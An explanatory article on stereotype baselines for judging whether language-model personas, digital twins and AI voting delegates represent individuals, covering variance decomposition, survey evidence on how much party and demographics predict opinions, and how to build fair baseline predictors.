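# Demographic and Partisan Stereotype Baselines for Judging Whether a Language Model Represents an Individual

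## What a stereotype baseline is and what beating it shows

A stereotype baseline predicts a person's opinions using only the groups she belongs to, such as her party, age, religion or region. It is used to judge large language models, which now answer surveys and take positions on behalf of particular people. Suppose a model answers an opinion survey as a named woman and matches her own answers on most of the questions. Much of that agreement may require no knowledge of her as an individual. A stranger who knew only that she votes Republican and goes to church would get many of her answers right, and a stranger who knew nothing about her would still do fairly well by guessing what most people think. The model has to do better than both strangers before its score is evidence that it captures her views in particular.

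Individual-level alignment means that a model's answers match a particular person's own views, including the views that are unusual for people like her. *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (2024) proposed an early version, called "individualistic value alignment", and turned it into a task. The model reads statements of one person's values, infers her general outlook, and predicts what she would prefer in a new situation. The task used data from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, covering 94,000 people with about 242 statements each.

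### Labels, records and the baseline

A label is a group attribute of a person, such as party, age, religion or region. A record is material specific to that person: past answers, interviews, votes, writings or public statements. Even a long demographic profile is not a record, because many other people share each attribute in it.

Persona prompting means telling a model to answer as a person with a given description, which is often little more than a list of labels. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) gives a typical description of a constructed person: a politically moderate Black woman in her fifties who lives in a rural area and has a bachelor's degree, high blood pressure and a household income under $35,000. A digital twin is a more ambitious attempt, in which developers prompt or train a language model with one real person's record so that it answers as that person. *Synthetic Personalities*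 (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) draws nearly the same distinction and notes that researchers can combine twins into any segment of the population but cannot break a demographic persona down into individuals.

A product's name doesn't reliably show whether it represents an individual or a demographic stereotype. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) told the model in every case that it was the digital twin of "a specific human". In one version, only the participant's demographic answers followed this instruction. Only the other version added a record of the individual, with her answers about the product category and the brand, her results on psychological scales, and a log of what she had said in her own words.

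A stereotype baseline predicts a person's answers from their demographic or party labels, without using their individual record. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, describe its simplest form as a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. They fitted the table on one portion of their survey data and scored it on the same respondents as the language models. When party is the only label, the predictor is a partisan baseline. A cruder comparison is the item mean, which predicts the average human answer to a question for everyone.

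Chen and colleagues argue that a model's accuracy at predicting individuals can't be interpreted without comparing it with a baseline, and papers often omit this comparison. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reviews 52 empirical papers that use language models in place of human respondents. Six compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions, and none of the six reported how accurately the item mean would have predicted those answers.

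Some studies include a "demographics only" condition, which runs the same language model with a shorter prompt. That condition measures the model's stereotype of a group, which may differ from how members of the group answer. A model with a fuller prompt can therefore outperform this condition for Republicans and still be less accurate than a table of Republicans' poll responses.

### Four parts of an answer

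The reasoning behind the test rests on splitting each answer into parts. For person *i*, who belongs to group *g*, and question *q*:

answer(*i*, *q*) = item mean(*q*) + group deviation(*g*, *q*) + stable personal deviation(*i*, *q*) + noise

An invented case shows the arithmetic. A survey asks people to rate their support for a higher petrol tax from 0 to 100.

- **Item mean.** The national average is 50.
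- **Group deviation.** Members of this woman's party average 70, so her group's deviation on the question is +20.
- **Stable personal deviation.** She drives a long way to work and dislikes the tax. Whichever month a pollster rang, she would answer about 30, which is 40 below her party.
- **Noise.** On the day of the survey she ticks 35. The extra 5 points have no cause that would survive a second asking.

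Her answer is 50 + 20 − 40 + 5 = 35. A predictor that gives everybody the national average of 50 misses it by 15 points. A partisan baseline predicts 70 and misses by 35, because her party's average is above the national average on this question and her answer is below it. A predictor that had learned her view would predict 30 and miss by 5.

Only correct predictions of a person's stable personal deviation are evidence that a model represents that individual, because anyone could predict the item mean and the group deviation without having met the person. No predictor can anticipate the noise, which therefore sets a retest ceiling on any predictor's score. In an American dataset that Ahn and colleagues analysed, noise made up 38.8% of the variation around item means.

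Ahn and colleagues use a version of this split without the group term. They treat an answer as the item mean plus a deviation made up of stable signal and noise, so their stable signal mixes what a woman shares with her party and what is unique to her. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, separate the two by dividing a human answer into a component predictable from the person's profile and an individual component. They built 14,000 artificial respondents, each from the attributes of one real participant in the European Social Survey, and asked two models to answer 15 attitude questions as those people. The models' answers correlated 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated typical answer for the profile, but only 0.28 and 0.26 with the actual person's answers. The profiles included personal values as well as demographics, so the split between profile and person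 does not exactly match the split between label and record. The results still show the pattern to worry about, in which the models reproduce the predictable component and largely miss the individual one.

Stable deviation and noise can look alike, since both spread people out around their group's average. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that simulated publics vary less within parties than real ones, and that adding noise to the answers does not fix this, but stable differences between people of the same party do help. A twin's answers may therefore look varied without reflecting anything about the individual it is meant to represent.

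What counts as personal also depends on which labels the baseline includes. If the only label is party, whatever a woman's religion and region add to her views counts as personal. If the baseline also includes religion and region, part of that deviation is explained by her membership in a narrower group. Beating a baseline therefore shows only that a model has improved on the labels in it. A model can beat a party-only baseline just by inferring from an interview that the speaker is an elderly Baptist.

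### A worked example

The numbers here are invented too. A woman answers 100 yes/no questions about public affairs. The national majority's answer matches hers on 60 of them, and the majority answer in her party matches on 75. A model that has read a long interview with her matches on 78. Its developer can truthfully report 78% agreement, 18 points better than the national majority, but predicting from her party alone would have gained 15 of those points. The gain over the baseline is how much better the model with the record scores than the stereotype baseline on the same people and questions, which here is 3 points.

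The model's 3-point lead over the party majority can arise in different ways. The party majority gives the wrong answer for her on 25 questions. These are her departures, the questions she answers differently from the typical member of her group. The model could score 78 by predicting three departures correctly and making no mistakes elsewhere, in which case it gave the party's answer on 97 of the 100 questions. It could also score 78 by predicting ten departures correctly and getting seven of her party-typical answers wrong. The first model is very nearly a party stereotype, while the second departs from the party line on 17 questions and is right on ten of them. Tossing a coin could easily produce a split of ten to seven, so a result of this size from one person is weak evidence, and the comparison needs many people.

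Published figures can be just as close. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025) asked a model whether a person would agree with a proposition, giving it her demographics, other beliefs of hers, both or neither. On political propositions accuracy was 50.1% with neither, 57.5% with demographics and 58.5% with both; on religious ones it was 50.0%, 63.1% and 65.7%. The record added between one and three points to what the labels had already supplied. (The labels-only figures come from a prompted model, so a table built from human answers might have set a higher bar.)

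In the same experiment, the model scored 56.8% on politics when given a person's beliefs without her demographics, almost what it scored with demographics alone. One would expect this if stated beliefs mostly revealed which side a person is on. Ten minutes of talk about guns and taxes usually reveals a person's party, so a model can still answer by stereotype when the prompt leaves out the labels. A good score from a record alone therefore proves no more than a good score from a profile until someone compares it with the baseline.

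A model can lose to the baseline even when it has picked up something real about a person, because it may also misjudge where the average answer lies, and that error can outweigh what it got right. Ahn and colleagues found that predicting the item mean outscored the language model in all four datasets they examined, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a 100-point scale, although the models' predictions did weakly track individual people. Failure to beat the baseline therefore shows that the model is no better than a stereotype at predicting a person's answers, but it does not show that the person's record had no effect.

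### Who depends on the difference

Many uses of simulated respondents don't require predicting how each person deviates from the average. A researcher estimating average support for a policy, for example, only needs the item mean to be right. Individual deviations matter when somebody claims to represent a particular person.

Personal assistants are the most common case. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the demographic profiles of 1,000 World Values Survey participants. For GPT-5.1, the profile raised the average correlation with people's real answers from 0.584 to 0.613. But for 80.8% of the people, the model's answers were closer to the centre of their demographic group than their own answers were, compared with about 50% among real people. The average correlation can therefore improve while individuals become less recognisable. The models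 had only demographic labels and no record of each person, so the result doesn't show how assistants with a long memory of their user would perform.

Accuracy matters more when a model acts as a political delegate, because its answer becomes a vote. Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, proposes giving each citizen an AI agent that votes on legislation according to the citizen's preferences. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models (those given extra training on a specific task) predict with about 70 to 77% accuracy which of two policies a citizen prefers. Whether that is good enough for a delegate depends on how accurately the citizen's party alone would predict the same choices. If party alone does nearly as well, the agent represents the citizen little better than a party-line vote would.

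*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system already in use, a public platform on which an agent interviews its user, stores a memory of her views and joins debates in her absence. Opinions that agents wrote from memory alone resembled one another more than opinions written after an interview on the topic (average similarity 0.745 against 0.649), and in one debate 36 of 54 opened with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and similarity is an indirect sign of misrepresentation, as Low and colleagues acknowledge. The opinions also seem to converge on the model's own default rather than on any group's view, which would be a worse failure than stereotyping because a stereotype at least describes the group correctly.

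Companies now sell survey twins. Kinzinger and Hartmann note that one vendor, simile.ai, raised $100 million in February 2026. In the largest public test so far, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) found that twins given a person's full record were no more accurate than the same model given only demographics, and warned of "an illusion of personalization".

If a model is said to represent individuals but only reproduces a group stereotype, its errors are uneven across people. Even a perfect stereotype misses each person by her stable deviation from the group, plus noise. For a typical party member, that error is almost zero, and she may never notice that her delegate is generic. Nearly all the error falls on people like the pro-life Democrat or the Republican who wants a carbon tax, on the questions where being represented as an individual matters most.

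Models also seem to do worse on people whose views are unusual for their group than the arithmetic alone would explain. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (2024) tested personas whose stance is unlikely for their group and found that models were on average 9.7% less steerable towards them than towards typical personas, with the largest gap for political personas. Those models are now old, but *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026), which tried to fix the problem, reports that its own method still sometimes fails in this way. Given a socially liberal persona who supports military spending, the model often reduces the persona to a single consistent type.

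### The steps of a test

1. Find out how much the labels explain. Measure, among real people and on the questions at hand, how far party and demographics predict the answers.
2. Build the baselines from other people's answers: first the item mean, then party alone, then the fuller set of labels.
3. Choose a score that a generic answer cannot inflate, and estimate the retest ceiling.
4. Give the model each person's record, hold back the questions to be predicted, and compute the gain over the baseline. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) did the holding back by date, building personas from survey histories before 2023 and predicting later answers.
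5. Trace the gain to its source. Remove the labels, then the record, and run a shuffled control, in which each person's profile or predictions go to somebody else, to see whether the score falls.
6. For a politician, use the party line as the baseline. For anyone famous, check whether the model could have met the answers in its training data.

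## How much party and demographics predict people's opinions

A stereotype baseline can predict a person's opinions only as well as their party and demographic labels allow. The usual measure of how well labels predict opinions is explained variance, the share of the differences between people's answers that a predictor accounts for.

### Explained variance

To compute it, take the predictor's error on each person, square it and add up the squares. Do the same for the item mean. Then:

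R² = 1 − (sum of the predictor's squared errors ÷ sum of the item mean's squared errors)

An R² of 0 means the predictor does no better than the item mean, and an R² of 1 means it makes no errors. When the predictor is the average answer of each person's group, statisticians call R² eta-squared (η²). The term R² also covers regressions that combine several labels.

The invented petrol tax question will do again, now with eight people. The woman who ticked 35 is the last member of party A.

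| Party | Answer | Squared error of the item mean (50) | Squared error of the party average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (average 70) | 95 | 2,025 | 625 |
| A | 80 | 900 | 100 |
| A | 70 | 400 | 0 |
| A | 35 | 225 | 1,225 |
| B (average 30) | 10 | 1,600 | 400 |
| B | 20 | 900 | 100 |
| B | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 50 | 0 | 400 |
| Total | | 6,150 | 2,950 |

So η² = 1 − 2,950/6,150 = 0.52, meaning party explains 52% of the variance. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) falls by a smaller proportion, 31%, from 27.7 to 19.2 points, because η² is calculated from squared errors. A label that explains 10% of the variance cuts the typical error by only 5%.

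Adding a label to an ordinary regression never lowers R² on the people used to fit it, even if the label is irrelevant to their opinions. R² computed on other people is more informative, and it is the fair comparison for a language model's score.

### From toxic comments to presidential approval

*Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) measured how much raters' attributes explain their ratings before examining what a language model could do with those attributes. It used ten datasets in which people had rated short texts, mostly from social media, for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony. Each dataset also recorded attributes of the raters, usually demographic ones. Hu and Collier regressed the ratings on these attributes and gave each text its own intercept, so that differences between the texts, such as one comment being more toxic than another,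 would not be attributed to the raters.

The raters' attributes explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance in their ratings, and less than 10% in nine of the ten datasets. The dataset with the highest figure also included raters' attitudes and media habits. Differences between the texts explained far more, up to about 70%. Neither the texts nor the attributes explained the remaining 25% to 70%.

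Votes look completely different. Hu and Collier ran a comparable regression on the 2012 presidential vote, using the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of voters, and explained 72% of the variance. They then chose 21 other questions from the same survey. The shares for some of them were:

| Question (ANES 2012) | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Approval of the president's handling of the economy | 66% |
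| How much the president is to blame for the poor economy | 61% |
| Support for government services and spending | 48% |
| How often the respondent prays | 40% |
| Same-sex marriage | 33% |
| Interest in following campaigns | 27% |
| Adoption by gay and lesbian couples | 24% |
| Immigration status checks on suspects | 22% |

Hu and Collier's "persona variables" include more than labels. For the vote, they cover attitudes and behaviour as well as demographics, so the survey figures probably overstate what a stereotype baseline could reach. The ordering is still informative. Opinions of one party's leader are the most predictable, and they come close to restating which side a person is on. Policy questions that don't follow the main disagreement between the parties are much less predictable, although even the lowest of them is twice as predictable as the most predictable set of text ratings.

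### Votes, parties and policy opinions

Kim and Zilinsky (2022), in *Division Does Not Imply Predictability*, used ANES surveys from 1952 to 2020 to separate demographics from party, which the 72% figure combines. For each election, they fitted models on 80% of the respondents and tested them on the rest. Given age, gender, race, education and income, a random forest (a method that averages many decision trees) correctly predicted 63.9% of two-party votes and told Democrats from Republicans with 63.4% accuracy. Adding religion, church attendance, region, marital status and several other labels raised these figures only to about 67%. Accuracy did not rise significantly over the seven decades for either vote or party, despite frequent claims of demographic polarisation.

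Adding party identification to the five demographic labels makes predictions of the vote more accurate. With party included, accuracy never passed 85% before 1992, but it has generally been 90% or more since 1996.

These accuracies can be roughly converted to explained variance, the scale of Hu and Collier's figures. If the two sides are equal in size and a predictor is equally accurate for each, an accuracy of *a* corresponds to an explained variance of (2*a* − 1)². An accuracy of 63.9% therefore corresponds to about 8%, and 90% to 64%. Basic demographics predict Americans' votes about as poorly as they predict Americans' views of a rude tweet. Nearly all the predictive power in the vote regressions must come from party and attitudes close to it.

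Kim and Zilinsky found that adding respondents' positions on policy issues to party and demographics improved the accuracy of vote predictions by half a percentage point on average. Adding every other survey answer improved it by another 7.9 points, but those answers included judgements closely tied to the vote, such as whether the Democratic candidate was honest. A record of someone's policy views would therefore add almost nothing to a vote prediction that already uses party and demographics. A digital twin that predicts votes with 90% accuracy has probably only matched the partisan baseline.

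Opinions on policy are a different matter, and there the best evidence comes from asking people the same thing twice. Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan (2018), in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, reanalysed a survey of 1,137 Americans from January 2014, 513 of whom answered again in late February. The respondents placed themselves on scales covering 13 policies, from Medicare to gun control. For person *i*, issue *j* and survey wave *t*, the model treats the underlying answer as a sum:

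answer(*i*, *j*, *t*) = ideology(*i*) × weight(*j*) + idiosyncrasy(*i*, *j*) + instability(*i*, *j*, *t*)

The ideology term is a single number for each person's position on a left–right line, and it matters more for some issues than for others. Idiosyncrasy is whatever else in a person's answers stays the same from one wave to the next, and instability is the part that changes. On average across the issues, ideology accounted for 14% of the variance, idiosyncrasy for 42% and instability for 45% (the shares are rounded).

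"Ideology" here means what someone could predict from a person's other answers, so the 14% is not the share that a party label explains. It is still a useful guide to that share, because party affects policy opinions largely by sorting people along one ideological dimension. Adding a second dimension raised the share to 24%. The share also rose from 14% to 20% when Lauderdale and colleagues used a coarser answer scale, which recorded only whether a person wanted policy to move left, move right or stay put. People's politics predict which way they want policy to move better than how far, so a survey of yes/no questions will tend to make a baseline built on party look more accurate.

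Issues vary widely around the average. Opinions on Medicare, taxes, social security and health care were the most ideological. Opinions on immigration and marijuana were among the most stable, but a person's other positions barely predicted them. Opinions on unions were neither stable nor ideological. These results are from 2014, and parties take up new issues, so a tester should take new measurements for the questions being tested instead of relying on these results.

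How predictable opinions are depends on the respondents as well as the questions. Ideology explained 23% of the variance among respondents who knew a lot about politics and 12% among those who knew little, and the better informed also changed their answers less. It explained 55% among state legislators and 15% among citizens on the same issues. A party label should therefore predict opinions better in a panel of political enthusiasts than in the general public, and better still among politicians.

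This pattern also appears outside the United States. In *Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice*, Vivyan, Lauderdale and Hanretty (2025) analysed British panel surveys and concluded that idiosyncratic policy opinion is widespread in Britain and shapes how people vote. So, at least on policy, people hold real idiosyncratic opinions that a model of an individual could capture.

### What happens when the labels go into a prompt

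In the second half of their study, Hu and Collier prompted six large language models, from Llama-2-70b to GPT-4, to predict individual ratings with and without a description of the rater's attributes. The gains from adding the description were small and uneven. For irony, where the attributes explained 9% of the variance, adding them raised the models' R² by one percentage point on average. On one toxicity dataset, GPT-4 did slightly worse with the description (0.53) than without it (0.56).

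On that same dataset, Llama-2-70b rose from 0.17 to 0.40, although the attributes explained only about 3% of the variance. Knowledge of the raters seems unlikely to account for so large a gain. The longer prompt probably improved the model's ratings generally. An improvement after adding labels is therefore weak evidence that the information in the labels caused it.

Hu and Collier paired each of the 21 survey questions with two sets of attributes and plotted the models' R² against the regression's for all 42 combinations. The relationship was roughly linear, with prompted models predicting better when the attributes explained more of the variance in real people's answers. The best model captured 81% of the variance that the regression could explain. No model did better than the regression, and where the regression explained less than 10% of the variance, the models often explained none.

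Those models are long obsolete. The weakness of the labels is a fact about people, however, and a better model cannot repair it. (A better model could find combinations of labels that a simple regression misses, which is why Hu and Collier call their regression a weak baseline.)

Later work has mostly confirmed that describing a person with labels in a prompt does not reliably help a model predict their answers. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, gave two models eight demographic attributes of real Americans and compared the models' answers with and without this persona in the prompt. Across more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs, they found no clear overall improvement, and in many cases the persona made the answers worse. Both models were small and one dates from 2023, so the result is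 weak evidence about frontier models.

More description doesn't necessarily help either. In a simulation of Korean citizens, *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared the share of personas choosing one of two options with the share in a human survey. Over eight questions, the average gap was 41 percentage points with no persona, 30 with demographics and 31 with a full persona. On one question about climate technology, 76% of the demographics-only personas chose the first option, compared with 12% of the full personas and 51% of the people surveyed. Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) review this literature in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* and find few regularities except that the choice of attributes matters and a longer list isn't reliably better. They cite an experiment by Luz de Araujo and colleagues in which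 irrelevant details, such as a favourite colour, lowered performance by up to 30 percentage points.

The wording of a prompt also affects a model's answers, even when the demographic labels stay the same. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested nine ways of conveying the same race and gender to five open models. A prompt could instruct the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), describe the person in the third person, or present the facts as an interview, and it could state the group or imply it with a surname. Interviews and surnames brought the models' answers closer to the group's real opinions and produced fewer stereotypes. The smallest of the five models did best. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) describes related work in which dialect and explicit statements of group membership changed a model's responses more than names or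 past conversations did.

Hu and Collier shuffled and paraphrased their descriptions and reported minimal variation, but Llama-2-70b's R² on the presidential vote ranged from 0.28 to 0.39 across those versions. A difference that large can easily exceed the gain a developer hopes to show.

The choice of model can matter more than either. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, asked nine models to rate how harmful various claims were, as a man and as a woman. On abortion, the simulated gap between women and men ranged from 3.42 points in one version of GPT-3.5 to −0.10 in GPT-5-mini, on a scale with a maximum of six. A model's rating for an average person should fall between its ratings for the average man and the average woman, but only 12 of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt passed a test that required this for 80% of claims. Results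 from a labels-only prompt therefore apply only to the model and wording used, and models often exaggerate the effect of a label.

### Why a weak label can still be hard to beat

Explained variance (R²) measures how well a label such as party tells people apart, not how often a guess is right. If nearly everyone gives the same answer to a question, guessing that answer for everyone will be right almost every time, even if party explains only 2% of the variance. A low R² therefore doesn't show that modelling individuals would predict answers much better.

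Take four invented yes/no questions in a country with two equally large parties.

| Question | Yes in party A | Yes in party B | Variance party explains | National majority is right | Party majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should hospitals publish waiting times? | 94% | 86% | 1.8% | 90% | 90% |
| Will you vote for party A? | 90% | 10% | 64% | 50% | 90% |
| Should the state own the railways? | 75% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
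| Should the clocks change twice a year? | 55% | 45% | 1% | 50% | 55% |

Party explains most of the variance in votes and almost none of the variance in opinions about hospitals, yet predicting that each person agrees with their party's majority is right for 90% of people on both. On hospitals, predicting the item mean for everyone would be just as accurate. In both cases, a model given a long interview can improve accuracy by at most ten percentage points.

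Those ten points are also hard to gain. Switching the answer on hospitals to "no" helps a model only if the person is more likely than not to say no. She starts with a 90% chance of saying yes, so something in her record would have to be more than nine times as likely to come from a person who says no as from one who says yes. Few remarks in an interview are such strong evidence. On the railways question, a factor of three would be enough. Similarly, Fröhling and colleagues expect persona prompting to work worst on lopsided questions, because a model's default answer already leans towards the majority view and extra attributes mostly risk pulling it away.

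Predicting from party gets only 55% of answers to the clocks question right, so there seems to be a lot of room for improvement. But better prediction is possible only if people have settled views about clocks. If most of them answer according to mood, the remaining 45 points are noise, and no record of a person would improve the prediction. Finding out which is the case requires asking the same people again.

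Suppose Lauderdale and colleagues' variance shares held for a question with answers from 0 to 100, on which predicting the item mean gives a typical error of 30 points. A baseline that captured all of the one-dimensional ideology would reduce the typical error only to 27.8 and leave 86% of the variance unexplained. But more than half of that unexplained variance is instability, so even perfect knowledge of everyone's settled views would leave a typical error of 20.1. The room for improvement over the baseline is therefore about 8 points, rather than the 28 that a naive reading of the R² suggests.

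A model can also fail to improve on the baseline because its predictions depart too far from it. Let the baseline's typical error be σ, and suppose a model shifts the baseline's predictions up for some people and down for others, by a typical amount *s*. If the shifts correlate with the baseline's errors at *r*, the new mean squared error is σ² + *s*² − 2*rs*σ, which is lower than the baseline's only when *s* is smaller than 2*r*σ. With σ at 28 points and a correlation of 0.2, the typical shift has to stay below about 11 points. A typical shift of 15 points gives an error of 29, which is worse than the baseline, even though the shifts tend to be in the right direction. The error is lowest, at 27.4 points, when the typical shift is 5.6 points. This may partly explain why the models that Ahn and colleagues tested did worse than the item mean.

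A twin's accuracy also depends on what the record contains. The idiosyncratic 42% is, by definition, the part of an opinion that a person's position on the ideological line doesn't predict. A twin built only from her views on other subjects can mainly predict the ideological share, which is 24% if it uses two dimensions, and that would reduce the typical error to 26.2 points. The error can get much closer to 20 points only if the record includes something she has said about the issue itself, or if the model finds connections between opinions that two dimensions miss.

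## Building the baseline predictors

A tester should build several baseline predictors, from a random guesser to a regression on every available label, and report each one's score. The tester should base the main claim on a comparison with the strongest baseline.

| Predictor | Data it needs | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random answer | The list of answer options | The model's answers have some connection to the question |
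| Item mean, or most common answer | Other people's answers to the question | The model can tell people apart to some degree |
| Party alone | Those answers, plus each person's party | The model knows more than which side a person is on |
| Lookup table of demographic cells | Those answers, plus several labels and enough people in each cell | The model knows more than the typical answer of a narrow group |
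| Logistic regression or random forest on all labels | Those answers, plus every label the model receives | The model has probably used something in the record that the labels don't supply |
| Language model told only the labels | A prompt, and no human answers | The record improved that particular model's answers |

Each predictor from the random answer to the regression uses more data than the one before it and usually scores higher. The prompted language model has no fixed place in that order. Researchers often use it as their only stereotype baseline because it needs no human answers, but it can score lower than the item mean.

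A random guesser is right half the time on a yes/no question and a tenth of the time on a ten-point scale. Taday Morocho and colleagues included this baseline to separate real agreement from luck. The baseline is most useful on long scales, where a low accuracy may be close to chance.

The item mean suits a score that gives credit for near misses. If only exact matches count, the tester should use the most common answer, because the mean can fall on an answer that hardly anyone gives. Some studies instead use a language model with no persona as the baseline. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, models answered each question 500 times with no information about any respondent, and Fröhling and colleagues repeated each question as many times as their survey had participants. This comparison shows whether a persona improves the model's answers, but it can't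 show that the model beats the human average, because a model that misjudges the average may improve whenever a persona shifts its answers in the right direction.

A lookup table estimates every combination of labels separately. A logistic regression estimates one effect per label and adds the effects up:

log-odds of agreeing = constant + effect of party + effect of age + effect of religion + …

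The log-odds is the logarithm of the chance of agreeing divided by the chance of not agreeing, and the regression assumes each label changes it by the same amount whatever the other labels are. Every Baptist in the survey therefore helps estimate the effect of being Baptist, so the regression can make a sensible prediction even for a combination of labels that only two people share. The assumption isn't always true. Churchgoing, for instance, might go with different politics among white and Black Americans. A random forest can find such differences, but it needs more data to do so reliably.

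### Cells with too few people

Each label added to a lookup table multiplies the number of cells. Chen and colleagues built a table for the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American adults, using five levels of degree, three racial categories, two sexes and seven self-described political positions, which makes 210 cells. An average question had about 8,600 answers, and half of them went into the table. The average cell therefore held about 20 people, and rarer combinations held far fewer.

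The table handled sparse cells by back-off, which means replacing them with coarser ones. When a cell held fewer than 20 people, the table used everyone with the same degree and race, and if that group was also too small, it used the most common answer overall. This dropped political views at the first step, although they are probably the most useful of the four labels for questions about guns or abortion. A table for political questions should drop party last.

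A cell of 12 people still holds some information, which back-off throws away. Shrinkage keeps it by averaging the cell with a larger group:

estimate = (people in the cell who agree + prior weight × party average) ÷ (people in the cell + prior weight)

Suppose a cell contains 12 young Republican women with degrees. Nine of them (75%) agree with a statement, compared with 60% of all Republicans. With a prior weight of 20, the party average counts as 20 more respondents, 12 of whom agree. The estimate for the cell is (9 + 12)/(12 + 20), or about 66%.

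This estimate is closer to the party average than to the cell's own figure, which is appropriate because a sample of 12 people is imprecise. If the true figure in the cell were 60%, samples of that size would typically be off by 14 points, so a result of 75% would not be unusual. Using a prior weight of 20 means assuming that cells typically differ from their party's average by about 11 points. If they differ more than that, the weight should be smaller. Researchers usually choose the weight by trying several values on part of the fitting data.

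Under a strict 20-person rule, the prediction for this cell would not use its members' answers until the cell had 20 people, and would then jump to the share of those 20 who agreed. With shrinkage, the estimate changes gradually as people are added. If 75% of the cell kept agreeing, the estimate would be 66% with 12 people, 68% with 20 and 74% with 200.

Under exact-match scoring, shrinkage changes a prediction only if the most common answer in the cell differs from the most common answer in the party. If five of the 12 women agreed, the raw cell share (42%) would predict "disagree", while the shrunk estimate of (5 + 12)/32 = 53% would predict "agree".

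### Which people and labels the baseline may use

A tester must fit the baseline on different people from those it will predict. In a cell with one member, a table built from everybody's answers returns that member's own answer, so it is always right. The effect is smaller in a cell of 12, but it still makes the baseline look better than it is. Chen and colleagues used half of their respondents for fitting and the other half for scoring. The tester also has to choose settings such as the prior weight using only the fitting half. Otherwise, the tester could try ten versions and keep the one that happened to score best on the other half.

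A company with only 200 twins has too few people to split this way. It can instead fit the baseline on a larger survey that asked the same question at about the same time. It can also divide the 200 people into ten groups and predict each group's answers from those of the other nine, though a sample that small supports little more than a party-only baseline.

The baseline should also receive every label that the model receives. In the GSS test, Chen and colleagues gave the language models seven: age, sex, race, degree, region, political views and party identification. Their lookup table used four of these and left out party. It scored 58.9%, while a logistic regression on all seven labels scored 62.2%. A twin scoring 61% would beat the table and lose to the regression, so a developer who reported only the table could claim a success that came from the missing labels. (The method matters as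 well. A random forest with the same seven labels scored only 58.3%.)

The same rule applies to labels that a model can infer from the record, such as religion or approximate age from an interview. The simplest solution is to collect a full set of labels by questionnaire from everyone in the test.

Some attributes, such as self-described ideology and past votes, are harder to classify. They are answers to survey questions, so they could count as part of a person's record, but millions of people share each answer, so they could also count as labels. Treating them as labels makes the baseline harder to beat and makes beating it more convincing. If the choice could change the conclusion, a tester can report the result both ways.

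### Fitted baselines against prompted models

Chen and colleagues compared four baselines (the most common answer, the lookup table, the logistic regression and the random forest) with four language models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and open Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters). They used ten GSS questions from 2016 to 2024, on topics such as happiness, abortion, gun permits and confidence in banks, and 16 questions from the World Values Survey (WVS) in 63 countries. For each question, they scored predictions for about 100 people.

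Each model responded to two kinds of prompt, one for a single answer and one for a probability for every option. For the second kind, the option with the highest probability counted as the prediction.

| Predictor | GSS, single answer | GSS, probabilities | WVS, single answer | WVS, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 58.3% | 17.0% | 26.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 58.9% | 23.6% | 27.7% |
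| Llama 8B | 49.6% | 50.9% | 17.9% | 18.2% |
| Llama 70B | 56.9% | 58.2% | 24.9% | 26.7% |
| Lookup table | 58.9% | 58.9% | 38.8% | 38.8% |

On the GSS, the best model only tied with the lookup table, and the regression beat the table and every model by more than three points. On the WVS, every model scored 11 to 22 points below the table.

On the WVS, Haiku's single answers matched exactly 17% of the time, only slightly more often than random answers would (about 15%, since 11 of the 16 questions have ten-point scales). The gap between the models and the table is much smaller when near misses get credit. The models' average error was 1.83 to 2.27 scale points, against 1.74 for the table. The table's lead on exact matches may come partly from having learned how people use a ten-point scale, which a model has to infer.

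Some of these scores are sensitive to small changes in the prompt. Reversing the order of the answer options changed about a tenth of the Claude models' GSS predictions and raised Haiku's accuracy from 58.7% to 60.6%, which would have put it above the lookup table but still below the regression. No one should rely on a narrow win over a baseline unless it holds up under such changes.

Excluding failures to answer can also inflate a model's accuracy. When asked for probabilities on the WVS, Llama 8B gave unusable output 85% of the time, and its 18.2% accuracy is calculated only on the rest. Counting the failures as wrong answers reduces its accuracy to 3%. A lookup table always returns an answer, so if a product must too, a fair comparison counts the model's failures as errors.

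Chen and colleagues also chose respondents to cover the combinations of degree and race, or the countries, instead of drawing them at random, so the accuracies might differ somewhat for the general public.

The study compares two stereotypes, one fitted to survey answers and the other drawn from whatever the language model had absorbed in training. Its prompts asked for the answer of a "specific person" but gave the model only labels, so the study doesn't test whether a language model can represent an individual. A model given interviews or past answers might still beat the fitted baseline, and Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to demographic prompting. Their result clearly supports using the fitted stereotype, rather than the language model's, as the standard for testing.

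### The stereotyping index

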